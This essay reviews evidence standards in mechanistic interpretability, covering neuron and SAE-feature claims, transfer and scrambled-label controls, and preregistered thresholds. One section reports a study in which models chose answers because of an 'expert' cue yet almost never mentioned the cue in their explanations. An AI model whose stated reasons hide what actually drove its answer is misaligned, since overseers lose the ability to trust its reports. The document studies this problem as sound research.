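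Identifying a mechanism, rather than just the roles of its parts, takes more than one intervention. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a motor area on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. One side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait was over. Together, these results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

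The last principle bears on the researcher's choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models that found the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a finding about the algorithm would recur even though a finding about a particular neuron would not.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, so an explanation that no result could contradict doesn't qualify. They also ask for faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching outputs isn't enough, because a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the answers in a table can give the same outputs.

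Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that a claim be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the system choose the masculine form. If the neuron detects doctors, the system is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. If it detects men, the system is working properly. Both descriptions fit all the training data and would do so in repeated tests, so only their predictions for new cases, such as a man who isn't a doctor, can tell them apart. The cat-and-car neuron poses the same problem, since most pictures of cats' faces also contain a V.

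Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods by their three criteria. One family is concept bottleneck models, networks that engineers constrain to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
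| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three. The "no" for SAEs fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their entries. Lee and colleagues also cite an SAE feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

The grades are the team's own judgments, and the comparison has no row for neurons. Grading whole methods also hides differences between claims. From the same pictures, a researcher could conclude that "this neuron responds to Vs and won't respond to a cat posed so that no V is visible" or that "this neuron responds to things that have something in common", but only the first claim is falsifiable.

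### Four tests of an attention head

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether evidence for weaker claims is enough to support a stronger one. It examined attention heads, which move information between words, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as the models answered simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

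Each head underwent up to four tests. A head is necessary if removing it damages the answers to one kind of question more than it damages answers to other kinds. It is decodable if a probe can read from its activation which operation the question requires. It is reversible if restoring its original activation repairs the damage. Its state is transferable if moving the activation from an addition question into a subtraction question makes the model add.

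Qwen's handling of questions about times looks like a good case for assigning a role to a head. Removing the five selected heads typically divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5 on these questions, but by no more than about 1.6 on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's activation on the words of the question repaired 82% of the damage it had caused. Many researchers would be content to say that this head represents the requested operation.

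Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, which made the answer that addition would give about 3.3 times as likely. But a control patch from another question with the same operation as the target made the source's answer about 3.8 times as likely. The head was carrying general context between questions, and nothing specific to addition.

Eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. In some cases the patch had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed the answer as much as the patch did.

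A head that fails the transfer test may still have a role. It could help the model keep track of the question, in which case it would be necessary and reversible without containing a portable instruction to add. The result counts against the claim that the head contains such an instruction, but a researcher who had claimed only that the model needs the head would not have to retract anything.

The test may also be too insensitive. Quirke checked it on a direction already known to make Qwen perform a comparison task. Adding the direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The prompts in the head experiments were also explicit, since each target question stated its own operation. In a tiny model trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention could override the instruction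 in one of three training runs, but the other two never formed a compact state to test.

Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that portable states are absent. The study also has a single author, and the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

Another experiment shows how a null result can be more informative. Quirke found a direction in Qwen that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside longer sums, then added that direction to the model's activations while it was answering. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, so the true rate is probably below 11%. Quirke had decided beforehand that 30% would be a meaningful effect, and so could rule out an effect that large for this direction at this place in the network.

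### A control for the variable itself

Language models often give reasons for their answers, which raises the question of whether the reasons have anything to do with how the models reached those answers. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this question to test what counts as evidence that a model uses a particular piece of information.

Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models in the study mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of their explanations of their answers. We can't tell from the text alone whether a model ignored the cue while writing its explanation or used it without mentioning it.

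Researchers usually look inside a network by finding a few components that account for most of an effect, moving activations from one run to another, or finding a direction that predicts the variable they are studying. Eftekharizadeh gave each method its own control. The components must account for more of the effect than others of the same type that matter just as much in general. Activations from a run with one cue must have an effect that activations from a run with a different cue do not. A direction fitted to the real cues must do more than one fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

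If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of its control, only the difference supports the claim:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

In the most impressive case, a direction predicted the cue very accurately ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect). In all three runs, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. Many papers would report only these two results. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so at most 39% of it could depend on which option the cue had named. Eftekharizadeh did not accept the first two results as sufficient evidence.

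None of the three methods passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by unequal amounts, and changing the cue had also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reported both problems along with the pass and did not change the criterion. The study has a single author and its main models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but the scrambled-label control takes few enough resources that other researchers could try it on larger models.

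Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established". This is right for a test of unknown sensitivity, but as a general rule it would be too lenient, because no number of failures would count against a theory. Quirke's limit of 11% is a better model for research on competing theories. It bounds the size of the effect the experiment could have missed, so readers can judge how much to lower their confidence.

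### Numbers fixed before the analysis

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an independent researcher set four numerical bars before explaining a network. The network was tiny, with about 104,000 parameters, and had learned to check whether brackets match and how deeply they are nested. McCann wrote a specification that gives each part of the network a role. To pass, it had to meet these conditions:

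- Its output probabilities differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on average, on a standard measure called KL divergence.
- Its weights match the network's with a mean squared error below 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that make no difference.
- Its predictions of what happens when someone changes one component correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects.
- Its predictions of the damage from removing one component do the same.

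The specification narrowly failed the first condition, with a difference of 0.000174. McCann reported a near-miss and traced most of it to the network's uncertainty about nesting depth. Without a fixed threshold, it would have been easy to call such a small difference a success.

It passed the other three conditions, but as McCann says, these passes mean almost nothing. McCann built the specification from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match, and the method for predicting the effects of changes was mathematically bound to agree with the measurements. Setting a threshold in advance is therefore not enough if the explanation is certain to meet it. The first condition was a better test because the explanation could fail it. When McCann altered the network's output so that it confused neighbouring depths, the difference from the specification grew nearly a thousandfold.

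The three easy conditions became real tests when McCann applied the specification to copies of the network from other training runs. The copies behaved almost identically, but their weights didn't match, and the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at only 0.52 to 0.69. In terms of the five claims, the mechanism did not recur, at least in the form McCann had described.

McCann suggests that separately trained networks compute the same thing in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one copy of a network reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have, but a single rotation of the activations fixed nearly all of the problem. McCann found similar results across nine versions of a 70-million-parameter language model, and says the rotations there look completely random.

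That last result needs an independent check. SAEs trained on different versions of the language model also had matching dictionary directions, with an average overlap above 0.9. A random rotation should have rotated those directions too, and in a space of 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated direction would typically have an overlap below 0.2. The bars were still useful because they made the mismatch specific enough for someone else to investigate.

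### The standards applied to a neuron and a feature

The best-known example on each side of the dispute is a single unit: the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 for the neuron picture, and the Golden Gate Bridge dictionary entry in the SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for hidden features. The table covers Hu and colleagues' two general principles, then the five claims in order.

| Standard | "The neuron detects V shapes" | "The SAE entry represents the bridge" |
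|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A person chose the description after seeing the images | Researchers chose the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty |
| Unit as a hypothesis | To do: compare with other directions in the same layer | Partly done: most of the features examined matched no single neuron |
| Information is present | Pool tables and V-shaped flames activate it, and a snail's shell doesn't | Text in several languages and pictures of the bridge activate it |
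| The network uses it | To do: switch it off and test recognition of cats and cars | Partly done: amplifying it changes the answers |
| It has a stated role | To do: show it bare Vs, and cats and cars without a V | To do: separate noticing the bridge from causing talk about it |
| The roles form a mechanism | To do: trace its inputs from line detectors and its outputs to later neurons | To do: find what computes it and what reads it |
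| It recurs | To do: look for it in retrained networks | To do: look for it with other SAE seeds and in other models |

The examples in Hindustan Times and IBTimes UK support the claim that the neuron's activation contains information about pointed shapes, but they don't show what the network does with this information.

The evidence for the bridge feature is one step stronger. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) points out that amplifying the feature made the model mention the bridge even where it was irrelevant, which tests for a cause instead of an association. The feature also does well on an informal version of Eftekharizadeh's control, because pushing the model along an arbitrary direction might garble its text but would be very unlikely to make it talk about this particular bridge.

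Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. This shows that the feature can affect the model's output, but the model may not rely on it at ordinary levels. A better test would be to remove the feature while the model answers a question about driving north from San Francisco, then check whether the answer omits the bridge but still includes the other landmarks. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged that mapping a model's representations was not enough to explain all its computations.

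Neither example therefore supports more than the second of the five claims. Researchers can read the neuron's connections directly from the weights, which gives it one advantage for the later steps. But even a neuron that met every standard in the table could have another function that nobody had tested. Neel Nanda's worry about incomplete descriptions would still apply, because none of the standards requires a description to be complete.

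### From single units to a whole picture

A theory of a network's internals is a claim about most of its parts, so one famous example can't establish or refute it. A fairer comparison would draw random neurons, random SAE entries and random directions from the same layer and report how often each of the five claims holds for each group. Cammarata's central claim, as thezvi summarises it, is mainly about what activates neurons. If the first claim held as often for neurons as for SAE entries, but the third and fourth held much more often for neurons, researchers would have good reason to prefer neurons as units of mechanism. If random directions did as well as either group, that would count against both theories.

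Some questions would stay open even then, because more than one set of units can fit the same measurements. McCormick addresses this problem for scientific discoveries that people make with the help of AI, and proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that rule out the alternatives, run a test on which the alternatives disagree, or report which alternatives survive.

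Cammarata could use the first option by saying that neurons are the right units if the non-linear step makes their axes special. Someone who trains an SAE could use the third by publishing the dictionaries from several seeds side by side. Either would make it clearer which claim a later failure counts against. If the axes turned out not to be special, Cammarata's conditional claim would lose its support, but his claim that many neurons are readable could still be true.

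### Would strict standards have ended good research programmes?

The programmes in this dispute would all have failed these standards when they began. The first Circuits papers relied heavily on people interpreting images and weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied features its authors had put into the data. A strict reviewer in 2022 could have demanded interventions on a large language model, but those interventions became possible through SAEs, which researchers built partly because of the toy model.

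The usual reply is that strict standards should govern which theories researchers accept, not which ones they pursue. Eftekharizadeh's study applies this division within a single experiment. It used one set of questions for development, where methods could fail and be replaced, and two of the three methods ended there. It used a separate set for testing and allowed one attempt for each method that reached it. If researchers keep trying new methods on the test questions until one works, that success is poor evidence.

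McCann's project also supports the reply, since failing the bars led to a new hypothesis instead of ending the work. But it only took one person some time on a small network. Larger projects need money and computing power, and the people who provide these often look at the same results as the people deciding what to believe. When SAEs failed practical tests at Google DeepMind, the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Strict standards for acceptance can therefore limit what researchers pursue, even if nobody intends it.

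It would help if researchers could publish weak evidence without overstating it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It ranked both on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to what would have happened otherwise. A hedge such as "may encode" didn't move a claim to a lower rung. Language models did the coding, and the papers weren't a random sample, so the study demonstrates the method better than it measures how often the field overclaims. Reviewers could use the same check to accept an early paper that claims "this neuron's activation predicts Vs" rather than "this neuron detects Vs for the network".

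The field has no held-out test set. Researchers have studied the cat-and-car neuron for years, so anyone who describes it now already knows most of the pictures that activate it. Researchers can still get ideas from it, but a fair test of those ideas would use neurons that nobody has described yet, ideally in a network that the people making the predictions haven't examined.
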